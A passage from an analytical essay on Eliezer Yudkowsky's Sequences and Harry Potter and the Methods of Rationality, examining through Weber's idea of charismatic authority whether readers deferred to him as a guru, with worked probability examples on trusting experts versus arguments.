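Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from its first weeks in November 2006 and published an essay there nearly every day through most of 2007 and 2008. He had come to think that discussions of Friendly AI usually broke down over general mistakes in reasoning before anyone reached the technical questions. He therefore wrote first about evidence and belief, then about bias, language, evolution, quantum physics and ethics, and left much of what he had to say about AI until late. Readers call the collection the Sequences because he grouped the essays into ordered series.

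No referee checked these essays either, so any authority he gained from them had to come from how he wrote and what readers could verify.

### One essay a day

Yudkowsky published an essay almost every morning and answered comments on the last one while he wrote the next. This gave him far more chances to impress readers than an academic author, who may get two or three a year. Weber argued that a charismatic leader has to keep proving his gift. Yudkowsky's essays were a kind of continual proof, though each showed only that he could write another good essay. The pace also made thorough checking impractical, since few readers had time to look up the sources of several hundred essays.

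Much of the content came from academics whom Yudkowsky cited, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors in judging probability and the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability theory. In March 2009 Carl Shulman, a LessWrong contributor, warned in a post titled "Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info" that readers would tend to overrate the person who passed ideas on to them. He cited a 1977 experiment in which observers watched a quiz and rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than the contestants, although they knew the roles had been assigned at random. Bloggers have the same advantage as the questioners because they choose their subjects. Shulman advised anyone tempted to hero-worship to read earlier authors who had reached the same conclusions independently.

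The style of the Sequences also contributed to their influence. In *Rat Traps* (2024), Sheon Han looks back on rationalist blogs as a former enthusiast who never joined the community. He describes Yudkowsky as reasoning out loud, one step at a time, and at his best making ideas fall into place like dominos. When every step is small and clear, readers feel that they have reached the conclusion themselves. This is a legitimate way to influence people if every step is sound, but a weak step is easy to miss in a long and pleasant argument. Han thinks the same habit also led Yudkowsky to reinvent existing ideas and to condescend.

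He named many of his points, and readers adopted the names. To "update" is to change a probability in response to evidence. "Inferential distance" is the number of steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what his listener already knows. Regular readers could use such a term and expect everyone to know the essay behind it, which saved a lot of time and also marked them as regular readers. Han, who counts both terms among the clichés of the genre, observes that outsiders resist persuasion by people who don't speak their dialect.

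The word readers used most was "Bayesian". To apply Bayes's theorem, a person takes the odds he gave a claim before seeing some evidence, and multiplies them by how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Yudkowsky presented the theorem as a law that binds everyone who reasons, including himself. A prophet's followers cannot check a revelation against anything outside it, but Yudkowsky's readers could check his claims using a theorem from Thomas Bayes, who had died nearly 250 years earlier. In practice they still had plenty to argue about, because the theorem doesn't supply the starting odds or the probabilities of the evidence.

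### December 2007

The essays came to depend on one another, as those from December 2007 show. In the first days of that month Yudkowsky described the "affective death spiral", or "happy death spiral", in which people who admire a big idea see its merits everywhere, admire it more with each new merit, and eventually cannot bear to hear it criticized. A few days later he described "evaporative cooling", in which doubters tend to leave first when something embarrasses a group, so the members who remain are on average more fanatical than before.

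On 12 December he combined these ideas in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. He started from press allegations that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness unless it constantly resists, just as a house in summer stays cool only while the air conditioner runs, so the alleged behavior could be explained without a hidden flaw in Wikipedia. He treated cultishness as a matter of degree and found some even in science, where editors may favor a famous name and journals try to counter this by hiding authors' names from reviewers. He also thought that calling the cause "rationality" gave no protection, since the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand had praised reason and still gone "semicultish."

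An essay on experts and arguments followed on 14 December, then several on groups that believe they guard the truth, including Ayn Rand's. On 18 December he published *The Litany Against Gurus*, a poem in which a teacher tells his pupil to learn as he learned, and then to envy, rival and surpass him. It ends, "I was never your city, / Just a stretch of your road."

Two short tales in the style of Zen koans followed three days later. In one, a novice who fears that his teacher, Ougi, leads a cult asks him for reassurance. Ougi agrees to prove that he doesn't if the novice first puts on a silly hat. When the novice does, Ougi points out that a man so desperate for reassurance would have paid a hundred silver coins just as readily. The story makes fun of obedience, though the teacher is still the wisest person in it.

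In *Cultish Countercultishness*, published on 30 December, Yudkowsky argued that people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult are usually afraid of looking strange, and that the same fear keeps members inside real cults once everyone around them believes. He said that he too worried about Singularitarians becoming a cult, and that teaching people how to think was "an inherently dangerous business". He advised readers to examine the group's reasoning and decide for themselves.

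By then a newcomer needed to have read several of the earlier essays to follow him. In one sentence he mentions group polarization, happy death spirals, uncriticality and evaporative cooling as topics he has already covered. The advice against seeking reassurance and the image of a swordsman who glances away to see if anyone is laughing both come from the koan. The essay of 12 December now also has a footnote linking to two essays published three and six days after it. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the essay of 14 December alone.

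Dense links made the essays better as a course, because a reader could fill any gap in a few minutes. They also made it harder to disagree with a single essay, because objectors often learned that another essay had dealt with their point and that they ought to read it first. This weak form of DUTY asked people to read before they argued, as a university seminar would, but the reading list was very long and one man had written nearly all of it.

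Readers eventually treated the list as a canon. In 2011 LessWrong members began to repost the essays in their original order, one a day. With each repost, including that of *The Litany Against Gurus*, the organizers asked people to reread the original, discuss it and help by posting the next day's essay. Another volunteer project, *Less Wrong 2008 Articles Summaries*, condenses each of that year's posts to a sentence or two. Both projects resemble what Weber expected of followers who turn a person's teaching into a tradition, although summaries are also an ordinary study aid.

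The warnings against cults helped some readers notice their own hero worship, but they also made the author look safe. Under *The Litany Against Gurus*, one commenter asked, "how many actual cult leaders write about how to avoid becoming a cult?" Another answered that plenty of religious and political organizations accuse outsiders of bias, claim to apply the same standard to themselves, and apply it unfairly. Under *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, one commenter hoped that a group devoted to rationality would at least be unable to dismiss criticism of its reasoning. Another replied that the group could redefine rationality to exclude the critic's methods.

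Yudkowsky complained in *Cultish Countercultishness* that whatever he wrote about cults felt like an offer of reassurance, and that a real "Evil Guru" would also argue elaborately that his group was not a cult.

### When an argument makes the expert unnecessary

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (14 December) gives Yudkowsky's most careful account of when to trust a person and when to trust an argument. In its example, a man named Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks, neither supported by an argument. He gives 90 percent probability to the one from Barry, a famous geologist, and 10 percent to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. He also hears two surprising claims about physics, and gives 90 percent to the one from David, who argues well, and 10 percent to the one from Ernie, who argues badly.

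Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles have produced equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and Barry's advantage nearly disappears. He also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, but David keeps his whole advantage. Someone who knows the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but after fully understanding it, has little left to learn from the authority.

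Yudkowsky explained the difference using the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it runs, the sidewalk is slippery 90 percent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

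Experts fit the same pattern if the truth of a claim affects the quality of the arguments for it, and the quality of the arguments affects what experts believe. When an expert's verdict depends on the truth only through the argument,

P(true | argument, verdict) = P(true | argument).

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. The argument for it has an 80 percent chance of being sound if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. An expert endorses 90 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones.

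Suppose the reader knows only that the expert has endorsed the argument. The probability of an endorsement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false. Since the starting odds were even, the claim is now 74 percent likely to be true.

A reader who knows for certain that the argument is sound should assign the claim a probability of 80 percent. The expert's endorsement should not change that probability, because the expert endorses a sound argument 90 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true.

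Most readers are less capable than that. Suppose the reader judges soundness correctly only 70 percent of the time. If he thinks the argument is sound, the same calculation with 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 62 percent. If the expert also endorses it, and the two make their mistakes independently, the figure rises to about 77 percent.

| What the reader knows | Probability that the claim is true |
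|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The expert endorses the argument | 74% |
| The argument is certainly sound, with or without the endorsement | 80% |
| The argument seems sound to a reader who is right 70% of the time | 62% |
| It seems sound to him, and the expert endorses it | 77% |
| It seems unsound to him, but the expert endorses it | 68% |
| It seems sound to him, but the expert rejects it | 32% |

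The last two rows show that this reader should side with the expert when they disagree. Only a reader who was also right 90 percent of the time could give both views equal weight. So the principle does not eliminate trust in people, and someone who cannot fully check an argument has good reason to defer.

Yudkowsky said much of this himself. He assumed that Arthur knew enough to follow the technical cases. He also wrote that nobody can completely avoid relying on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and may judge a step by intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. He thought people should give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from Jaynes than to the same statement from him. But he added that he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

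In the comments, Robin Hanson objected that people almost never give full technical cases to an audience able to understand them, and that what they publish is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people generally trust authority too much in cases they can partly judge for themselves. He made an exception for global warming, which he said involves so many observations that anyone who tries to check the evidence alone will do worse than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust.

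Hanson's objection applies especially to AI. In 2007 hardly anyone outside the community had examined the arguments for danger from superhuman machines, so even a careful reader saw mainly one side. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the belief that AI would improve itself very suddenly. It argues that great confidence in that belief was unreasonable in the early and middle 2000s, because the people who held it had not yet addressed counterarguments that others published later.

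The principle was convenient for Yudkowsky because it meant readers should disregard his lack of a diploma. It was also a serious invitation to check his work. Which mattered more depended on the subject. Readers could check the probability essays by doing the calculations themselves, but few could check his next large subject that way.

### Many-worlds and the physicists

Yudkowsky published a few dozen essays on quantum physics between April and June 2008. Quantum theory describes a particle by a wave function, which covers many possible outcomes at once and changes smoothly according to an equation. But when physicists measure the particle, they see one outcome. According to the older textbook account, measurement makes the wave function collapse to that outcome. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wave function never collapses. On his view, now called the many-worlds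 interpretation, every outcome occurs, and the observer divides along with the particle into versions that can no longer affect one another.

Collapse and Everett's view predict the same results for the experiments physicists can do in practice, but Yudkowsky argued that they were not equally credible. He considered collapse an extra law, and an odd one, because it would be sudden and random in a way that no other basic law is. He argued that a Bayesian should give the simpler theory a higher probability before any experiment, and that the experiments give no reason to change the ranking. He admitted that Everett's view left a puzzle about why some outcomes are more frequent than others, but he didn't think collapse solved it.

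In May Yudkowsky explained why he had included the physics. A reader had commented that many-worlds now seemed obvious to him, and that it was almost too good to be true that he understood something that brilliant physicists did not. Yudkowsky was delighted. He wrote that he had wanted one very clean case for the moment when he would ask readers to break their allegiance to Science, meaning the social institution, which waits for an experiment because it does not trust individuals to reason correctly without one. In his view, Bayes's theorem gave a definite answer about collapse and the institution did not, so a reader who accepted that answer had learned to judge without the institution's permission.

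Yudkowsky needed readers who would judge arguments about AI risk without waiting for experiments or professional agreement. Nobody could run a safe experiment on superhuman AI, and professional agreement might come too late.

The numbers in the last row of the table apply to most of these readers. Someone who judges arguments correctly 70 percent of the time, finds the case for many-worlds convincing, and learns that a competent physicist has examined and rejected it should put the claim at 32 percent. Yudkowsky answered that most physicists had never examined it in that way, because they had learned collapse first, as students, and had no professional reason to reconsider it. If he was right, their verdict was weak evidence about the quality of the argument, and the reader could stay near 62 percent, which was still far below the confidence Yudkowsky urged. Whether he was right depends on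 the history and sociology of physics, which an amateur reader knew even less about than wave functions.

In December 2009 he went further and proposed judging people on unclear questions by their answers to a few clear ones. His three "slam-dunks" were many-worlds, atheism and the impossibility of "p-zombies", imagined beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. He suggested that one might learn whether the economy would recover by phoning a thousand economists, asking whether they had a strong opinion on many-worlds, and seeing whether those who believed in it gave a different forecast from the rest.

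This is harmless as a research proposal, because the result could embarrass its author, but as a habit of mind it comes closer to DUTY than anything else in the essays. It gave readers a reason to doubt the general judgment of any physicist who rejected many-worlds. Yudkowsky treated disbelief as a sign of incompetence, whereas Weber's prophets treat it as a moral failing. The charge of incompetence is milder but just as hard for a dissenter to answer. Some LessWrong members later defended a weaker standard, which only required people to take many-worlds seriously and avoid bad objections to it.

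### Where he placed himself

Yudkowsky was unusually open about his own intellectual rank. In *The Level Above Mine* (September 2008), he described lending Jaynes's book on probability to a friend, Mike Li, who then compared Jaynes to "a thousand-year-old vampire". Vampires in fantasy usually grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave Li the same impression, and Li awkwardly said he didn't.

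Yudkowsky accepted this judgment, writing that he had not mastered any art as Jaynes had mastered probability, and might lack the native talent to do so. He had also asked a young colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew of anyone with substantially more natural intelligence than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, and Yudkowsky was disappointed that Herreshoff could think of anyone. He considered that Conway might be his superior in every respect, and that a younger person with Conway's ability might quickly solve the problems he had worked on for years.

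This modesty is strange because it puts a man with no publications in mathematics on the same scale as Jaynes and Conway, only somewhat lower. The scale measures something close to what GIFT describes, an inborn ability that study cannot supply. Yudkowsky also remarked that people cannot tell apart levels of ability far above their own. If so, an ordinary reader who found him brilliant could not tell how brilliant he was, or whether a working mathematician would be impressed.

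Readers had pressed him on this a few months earlier, under *The Litany Against Gurus*. A commenter named Carl asked him to name three people who surpassed him in particular areas of rationality, and others who did so in intelligence, altruism and philosophical creativity. Yudkowsky listed nine people, among them Kahneman, Jaynes, Gandhi, the Buddha and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he called "probably brighter than I am". Carl objected that six of the nine were dead and could neither condemn Yudkowsky's ideas nor compete with him for authority. He argued that a guru could say all of this and still think himself the most rational person alive. He suggested that it would count as evidence if Yudkowsky admitted he had been persistently more biased than some living colleague, such as Hanson or Nick Bostrom.

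Carl was using Yudkowsky's own Bayesian standard against him. If a guru and a modest man would give the same answer equally often, that answer does not help to tell them apart. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to signal that he was no guru. He then made the plainest claim to rank found in the essays or their comments: "I acknowledge no superior in my own specialty". He said he would expect to have many superiors outside it.

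Some readers did think Yudkowsky was far above them. "You are far ahead, but I think I can catch up," one wrote under the poem. Another granted that Yudkowsky was his guru on AI, "at least until I get good enough to make advances of my own". Unlike Joseph Smith's followers, who did not expect to translate golden plates themselves, both readers expected to catch up, as the poem recommends.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in March 2009 in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, where he described reading Hacker News, a forum run by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham was rich, asked readers for no donations and had no plan to save the world, yet people accused him of leading a cult, in the same tone Yudkowsky knew from his own forums. Yudkowsky concluded that nonconformists are simply uncomfortable with strong admiration, and that it should be acceptable to call something wonderful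 without listing one's disagreements. He called Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he had ever read, and declined to moderate the praise.

The comparison with Graham shows that a person can attract the accusation without deserving it. It doesn't clear Yudkowsky, who, unlike Graham, asked for donations and wanted to save the world. Yudkowsky conceded both differences.

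One reader replied that he had worked through about half of Yudkowsky's recommended books, wondered whether this made him a follower, and decided to stop when the recommendations stopped being good. He agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything and said he knew no way to prove his independence "except the hard way". Another wanted to be as intelligent as Yudkowsky and was trying to read everything Yudkowsky had read, including the science fiction. It bothered this reader that Yudkowsky had warned against doing this in an essay about novice editors who copy the surface of what masters do.

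Weber's exemplary prophet fits this second reader very well, because nobody ordered the reading and the reader imitated a life in the hope of the same result. On GIFT, the comments from these years show a good deal of awe, mostly from people who thought study would bring them closer to the man they admired. They saw him more as pupils see a master than as disciples see a prophet, though he suspected that much of the difference between him and them was inborn.

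### A declaration of agreement

In May 2012 a LessWrong member writing as Grognor declared that he agreed with the Sequences completely, though he found two tiny points on which he differed from Yudkowsky. He opened with another member's maxim that forming one's own opinion is no more necessary than building one's own furniture. He listed the controversial parts, including many-worlds, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and the view that mainstream science is too slow and that individuals can do better with Bayesian reasoning. He asked anyone who disagreed to say so without giving reasons, because he didn't want to repeat tired debates.

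Grognor thought it possible, though unlikely, that he did not know enough physics to see why Yudkowsky was wrong about many-worlds. Yudkowsky had chosen the quantum essays to free readers from an authority, but Grognor was plainly deferring to Yudkowsky after reading them. He deferred to others as well, agreeing with every essay he had read by the psychiatrist and blogger Yvain and using the opinions of another member, gwern, as a rule of thumb for finding true beliefs.

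The post drew about 250 comments, many of them critical. Grognor had listed members whose views he said he shared, and one of them was puzzled because the people on the list disagreed with one another. That member had also been arguing that the site needed better contrarians, and Grognor thought it didn't. Another commenter compared the declaration to some Orthodox Jews saying they believe everything a set of great rabbis taught, although the rabbis contradicted each other. He thought such statements mainly express loyalty to a group.

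The most damaging reply came from Will Newsome, who said he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts about three times. Two years earlier, he said, he would have accepted nearly the whole list, but after reading more widely he rejected its spirit and often felt stupid for having been so confident. He considered many-worlds a decent bet and a fairly standard opinion among quantum physicists, but objected that Yudkowsky had called it obvious without addressing the strongest alternatives. Newsome's own judgment is open to doubt, because he defended the possibility of supernatural events in the same thread. His charge of overstatement doesn't depend on that view, though, and a physicist could check it.

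After answering comments for days, Grognor regretted the post. He wrote that he had been careless about how it might change relations on the site, and he hoped he had not hardened anyone's position, especially his own.

Grognor wrote because he felt lonely, which counts against DUTY, the idea that readers owed Yudkowsky their agreement. If they had, someone who agreed with everything would have had plenty of company. Instead, Grognor expected people to call him a fanatic, and he apologized to them afterwards. By 2012, members could expect more trouble on LessWrong for agreeing with Yudkowsky completely than for disagreeing with him in part. On some subjects there was pressure to agree, and few people with standing on the site defended religion. But the thread gives little sign that readers owed agreement to Yudkowsky himself.

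### Distrust of experts and the search for another authority

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan blames part of the trouble in some later groups on the promises of the Sequences. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with these groups, as well as others who knew the community's early years. As Brennan reads them, the essays implicitly promise an art of thinking that can make people brilliant, successful and happy, and admit them to the small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue, and that newcomers find ordinary people using mental techniques they could learn from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

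Several interviewees told Brennan that the Sequences create "the raw material for a cult". Brennan adds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one. He kept his distance from community projects, beginning with Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He keeps people around him who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. But many readers arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will perfect their thinking and then give them a part in saving the world, and someone else can take the role he leaves open.

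The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew members of two of the groups, gave Brennan this explanation. Rationalists believe that society reasons badly, including when it trusts experts, so they try to work things out for themselves. Some of them can't, and look instead for someone who seems to have more insight. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities."

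Taylor's account fits the arithmetic of screening off. A reader who can judge an argument only 70 percent of the time gains a lot from a good adviser. If he has learned to discount professors but still cannot check the reasoning, he will take advice from whoever impresses him, without the usual way to tell whether that person is any good. Grognor's rules of thumb are a mild example of this.

Brennan's argument has limits as history. The groups Brennan examines most closely formed after Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences, and Brennan chose them because they went wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. If Brennan is right, the charismatic authority in those groups belonged mostly to people other than Yudkowsky, or to nobody in particular, since former members of one group insisted that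 no single person was to blame.

Another member of the community answered the charge of cultishness in the same year, in reply to a *New York Times* article. He went through a published list of ten warning signs and accepted only one, that members feel they are never good enough. He wrote that rationalists have no leaders to pledge allegiance to and no central organization whose rules they must follow. He had never met a rationalist who didn't disagree with Yudkowsky about something, and he thought a good critique of a popular writer was one of the fastest ways to gain status.

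The lack of a formal organization proves less than he supposed, because Weber's charismatic group has no formal rules or offices either. The quarrels with Yudkowsky are better evidence because they bear directly on DUTY, though the examples are from the community of 2025 and come from a man who was defending it. One commenter tested the method by answering the same ten questions as a loyal Mormon would. He cleared his church on almost every question, citing its annual votes of confidence and its guide for young people with questions. That may be fair, since the modern church is a settled bureaucracy. But a loyal Mormon in Ohio in 1836 could have given many of the same answers while Joseph Smith was still alive and receiving revelations.

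## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

On 28 February 2010 Yudkowsky posted the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) on FanFiction.Net, a site where amateurs publish stories about other writers' characters. He posted the last of its 122 chapters on 14 March 2015, bringing the novel to more than 660,000 words. J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter is an orphan who grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him. In Yudkowsky's version the aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the couple have given Harry a scientific upbringing. When he goes to Hogwarts, the school of magic, at eleven, he expects magic to follow laws and tries to discover them by experiment.

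Chapters came quickly in 2010 and then more and more slowly. Readers waited about eight months in 2012 for chapter 86. In an HPMOR author's note that December, Yudkowsky wrote that he had finished the chapter because his employer, the Singularity Institute, let him work on the novel full-time for a week.

The novel appealed to people who liked Harry Potter, a much larger group than the essays' audience of people who already cared about reasoning. Jeff Kaufman (2010) wrote on his blog that he had enjoyed Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes's theorem and tried to read more of him, but "was lazy and found it insufficiently entertaining". While home sick in October 2010, he read ten chapters of the novel and enjoyed them greatly, although he recognized the book as an "author tract". On the website Clearer Thinking, Moore (2015) recommended it to people who find cognitive biases and statistical formulas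 "a little dry and confusing".

### From essay to scene

Chapter 8 takes its lesson directly from *Positive Bias*, an essay in the Sequences. In the essay, a teacher writes 2-4-6 on the blackboard and says the numbers follow a rule. Students may propose other triplets, and he marks each one "Yes" or "No" until they think they know the rule. One student tries 4-6-2 (no), 4-6-8 (yes) and 10-12-14 (yes), then writes down an answer. Most people guess something like "each number is two more than the last", but the rule is only that the numbers increase. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the task and published it in 1960. Only 6 of his 29 students got the rule right at the first attempt.

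In the novel, Harry meets Hermione Granger on the train to Hogwarts. She has just seen a soda stain vanish from her robe, and he wants to know how she would find out why. First he gives her Wason's problem, handing her the rule on a folded piece of paper. She proposes triplets, hears "Yes" every time, and gives the wrong rule. Harry explains, in a passage that the blog post *Positive bias* (2014) quotes, that she never got a single "No", so the rule could just as easily have been "any three numbers". Then he invites her to try the soda problem again.

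Three possible rules are enough to show what she did wrong.

| Triplet | "Rises by two each time" | "Any rising numbers" | "Any three numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1-2-9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | Yes |

All three rules give a "Yes" for 8-10-12. By Bayes's theorem, that answer leaves the odds between them unchanged, as would a hundred more triplets of the same kind. Hermione could have found out which of the three rules was right by testing both of the other triplets.

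The scene is in one respect a better lesson than the essay, which describes an anonymous student failing. Readers of the chapter can play the game alongside the cleverest girl in the school, then try the soda problem themselves.

In March 2012 Yudkowsky set a much harder problem. In chapter 80, Hermione is on trial for trying to murder a classmate, Draco Malfoy, and the wizards' court is about to send her to Azkaban, a prison guarded by monsters called Dementors. Readers had a few days to work out how Harry would save her. The chapter's title includes the phrase "Taboo Tradeoffs", which the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses for exchanging something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. A LessWrong thread had passed 400 comments by 27 March, when the member bogdanb (2012) opened the next one for chapter 81.

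Gwern Branwen, the LessWrong member whose opinions Grognor had used as a rule of thumb, collected readers' guesses about the story in *Methods of Rationality predictions*. Some expected Harry to demand a trial by combat, or to order the Dementors to leave Hermione alone. Others expected him to claim a debt from Draco's father, Lucius, which he does. But Lucius also wants money, and Harry gives up his fortune and goes into debt to free Hermione.

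In *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, on the novel's website, Yudkowsky said he was amazed that readers had collectively found almost every part of the solution except the payment, and he apologized to those whose schoolwork had suffered. He thought they could have found the payment too by looking up Tetlock's experiment and taking the definition literally. He also told readers, "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author," after noticing that many had rejected simple answers for complicated ones or suspected him of planting false clues.

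Readers who followed this advice had to treat the story as evidence and trust the author not to cheat. They needed to trust him only as much as readers of detective stories trust a fair novelist, and they could check whether he deserved that trust when the next chapter came out.

### How many people it reached

By April 2012 the novel had 17,417 reviews and about 9.4 million page views on FanFiction.Net, according to the notes collected with *Progress Update: June 1st*. The page views included repeat visits, so the number of readers was far smaller. Yudkowsky also reported 2,934 likes on Facebook, only four of them from his Facebook friends.

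Branwen downloaded the reviews to find out whether Yudkowsky was losing readers because of long gaps between chapters. In *HP: Methods of Rationality review statistics*, he counted 18,911 reviews by November 2012, or about 19 a day since the start, and 33,332 by June 2017. Reviews jumped whenever a new chapter appeared and otherwise continued at roughly ten a day. The number of reviews each chapter received in its first week showed no clear upward trend. Branwen did not conclude that the readership had stopped growing, because many readers had probably moved their discussions to the novel's own website, opened in June 2011, and a Reddit forum, opened that November.

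Yudkowsky ended chapter 113, published in 2015, with Harry facing death and told readers to find an escape or get a sadder ending. The chapter received 2,026 reviews in its first week, nearly six times as many as any other chapter.

Such popularity was common on the site, however. Branwen found that another fan novel, *Unexpected Circumstances*, had 24,163 reviews in November 2012, although it began nine months after HPMOR. Many of HPMOR's readers may simply have enjoyed the story.

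Many of the novel's readers went on to LessWrong. Of the roughly 1,200 volunteers who answered the site's 2012 survey, 262 (22.1 percent) said that the novel had brought them there, almost as many as the 265 who had been there since Overcoming Bias and more than the 147 referred by friends. More respondents had read all of the novel so far (659, or 55.7 percent) than had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences (306), and 99 did not know that the Sequences existed until they took the survey.

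### Appeals in the author's notes

Yudkowsky published notes alongside the chapters. In them he thanked fans for drawings, gave advice on writing, and wrote about his move to Berkeley, his relationships and the weddings he officiated. He also told readers what to do next, ending one set of notes in April 2012 by reminding them that "the Sequences of Less Wrong await you, as they ever do".

From early 2012, Yudkowsky used his author's notes to recruit for a new nonprofit he was helping to launch with Anna Salamon and Julia Galef, soon named the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR developed exercises meant to turn knowledge about biases into habits. In the notes for chapters 77 to 81, he asked for staff and for Bay Area volunteers to spend three hours on a Saturday trying the exercises, preferably people who had not read the Sequences. Later notes advertised weekend and weeklong courses.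 *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, the announcement on LessWrong, listed prices of $650 for three days or $1,500 for a week, including meals and lodging. Another note advertised a free summer camp in Berkeley for 20 mathematically talented teenagers.

Some of the appeals for money used the story as a reward. In March 2012 Yudkowsky promised an update every two days, for as long as his finished chapters lasted, if someone gave $1.6 million to launch the center, though he said he did not expect anyone to do it. In December he offered to write full-time until the novel was finished if readers gave CFAR $1 million in total. A year later he told readers that his employer had allocated some time for the next chapters, so they had evidently not raised the million.

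*Author's Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013) announced that the investor Peter Thiel would match up to $250,000 in donations to MIRI, and that other donors would match up to $150,000 for CFAR. Thiel would match gifts from new major donors at three to one. If a new donor gave $2,500 and an employer added the same amount, Thiel would add $15,000, for a total of $20,000. Yudkowsky compared his readers to characters in a role-playing game, where the players' own characters matter and the rest are scenery. To be a player, he wrote, "you've got to involve yourself in the Plot". He thought important things are done by "whoever actually shows up" rather than by the people best suited to do them.

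This comes close to a summons, and its disregard for qualifications fits CALLING. But unlike Weber's leader, who picks his disciples individually, Yudkowsky let readers select themselves. The results were mixed. He called the May 2012 minicamp an overwhelming success but admitted that nobody yet knew whether it had changed anyone's life. That spring he also complained that few people had applied for paid consulting work and that the center was running out of test subjects. At least three-quarters of those who answered the 2012 survey's question about donations to the Singularity Institute and CFAR had given nothing in the past year.

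A later request is a clearer test of COMMAND. As the novel ended, Yudkowsky used *Author's Note 119* to ask readers to nominate it for Best Novel at the 2016 Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction, if they thought it deserving and were members of the convention that gives the awards. It did not become a finalist. Membership cost money, and organized voting by other groups distorted the nominations that year, but a leader with thousands of obedient followers could probably still have made his novel a finalist.

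### Secret orders

Yudkowsky had written fiction about rationalists before. In his March 2008 essay "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", he suggested half seriously that people would value physics more if they had to earn admission to it, as Pythagoras's followers did to his school. In the short story "Initiation Ceremony", a young man named Brennan descends a torchlit staircase to join a Bayesian Conspiracy and has to solve a probability problem. In "The Failures of Eld Science", published that May, a master of the order asks his pupils why the physicists of our time took so long to accept many-worlds.

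Weber contrasted ordinary training, which anyone suitable can receive, with the trials that warriors and magicians undergo to awaken or test a gift that a person either has or lacks. The stories borrow their robes and torches from such trials, but the problem Brennan faces belongs to ordinary training, because a textbook can teach someone to solve it. The stories suggest that Yudkowsky liked the romance of initiation and thought others would too, but they don't show that he built anything like it, and people applied to the minicamps by filling out a form that took 10 to 15 minutes.

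Yudkowsky used the idea again in HPMOR. Harry invites Draco, who believes that wizards with nonmagical parents are inferior, to join his own Bayesian Conspiracy, and they test the belief together. Draco becomes a scientist by abandoning it when the evidence goes against it. This kind of initiation requires a new member to give up a cherished belief but doesn't bind him to a leader, though Harry arranged the lesson and knows roughly how he wants it to end.

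### A hero to imitate

Harry looks like a good candidate for an exemplary prophet, who shows the way by his own life. He is a prodigy, as Yudkowsky said he had been, and he corrects his elders from the start. When Professor McGonagall turns into a cat, he objects that she has violated the conservation of energy, in an exchange quoted on LessWrong. He also considers himself responsible for everyone's welfare and intends to abolish death. Fans who wanted to think like Harry could follow his example and learn his techniques from the story.

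In his preface, Yudkowsky warned readers that not everything Harry does is a lesson in wisdom. In June 2012 he called it "a major flaw" that Harry does not lose badly until chapter 10, and he revised an argument with McGonagall because it looked too much like a victory for Harry. Harry's worst mistake is to trust Professor Quirrell, a brilliant and cynical teacher who shares his contempt for fools. Quirrell uses him to free a murderer from prison, has Hermione killed, and turns out to be Lord Voldemort, the villain of Rowling's books. Because the story shows a clever student ruined by his admiration for a clever teacher, it is some evidence that Yudkowsky did not want disciples.

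Readers disagreed about how well the warning worked. The hosts of the fan podcast We Want MoR (2019) complained that Harry acted like "a pretentious prick" in chapter 8 and wondered whether they were supposed to like or hate him. A hostile review by su3su2u1, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 and objected that Harry seldom acts and that little of what he does has consequences.

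The ending gives this objection some support. Harry brings Hermione back to life, defeats Voldemort and inherits the headmaster's power, so his arrogance does him less harm than it first appears to. The last chapters also reveal that his mind is partly a copy of Voldemort's, so study alone did not make him exceptional. This revelation is closer to GIFT than to the lesson of chapter 8. But those chapters did not appear until 2015, and before then readers could reasonably think that Harry's advantage over other children was mostly his education.

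### Ayn Rand and other novelists

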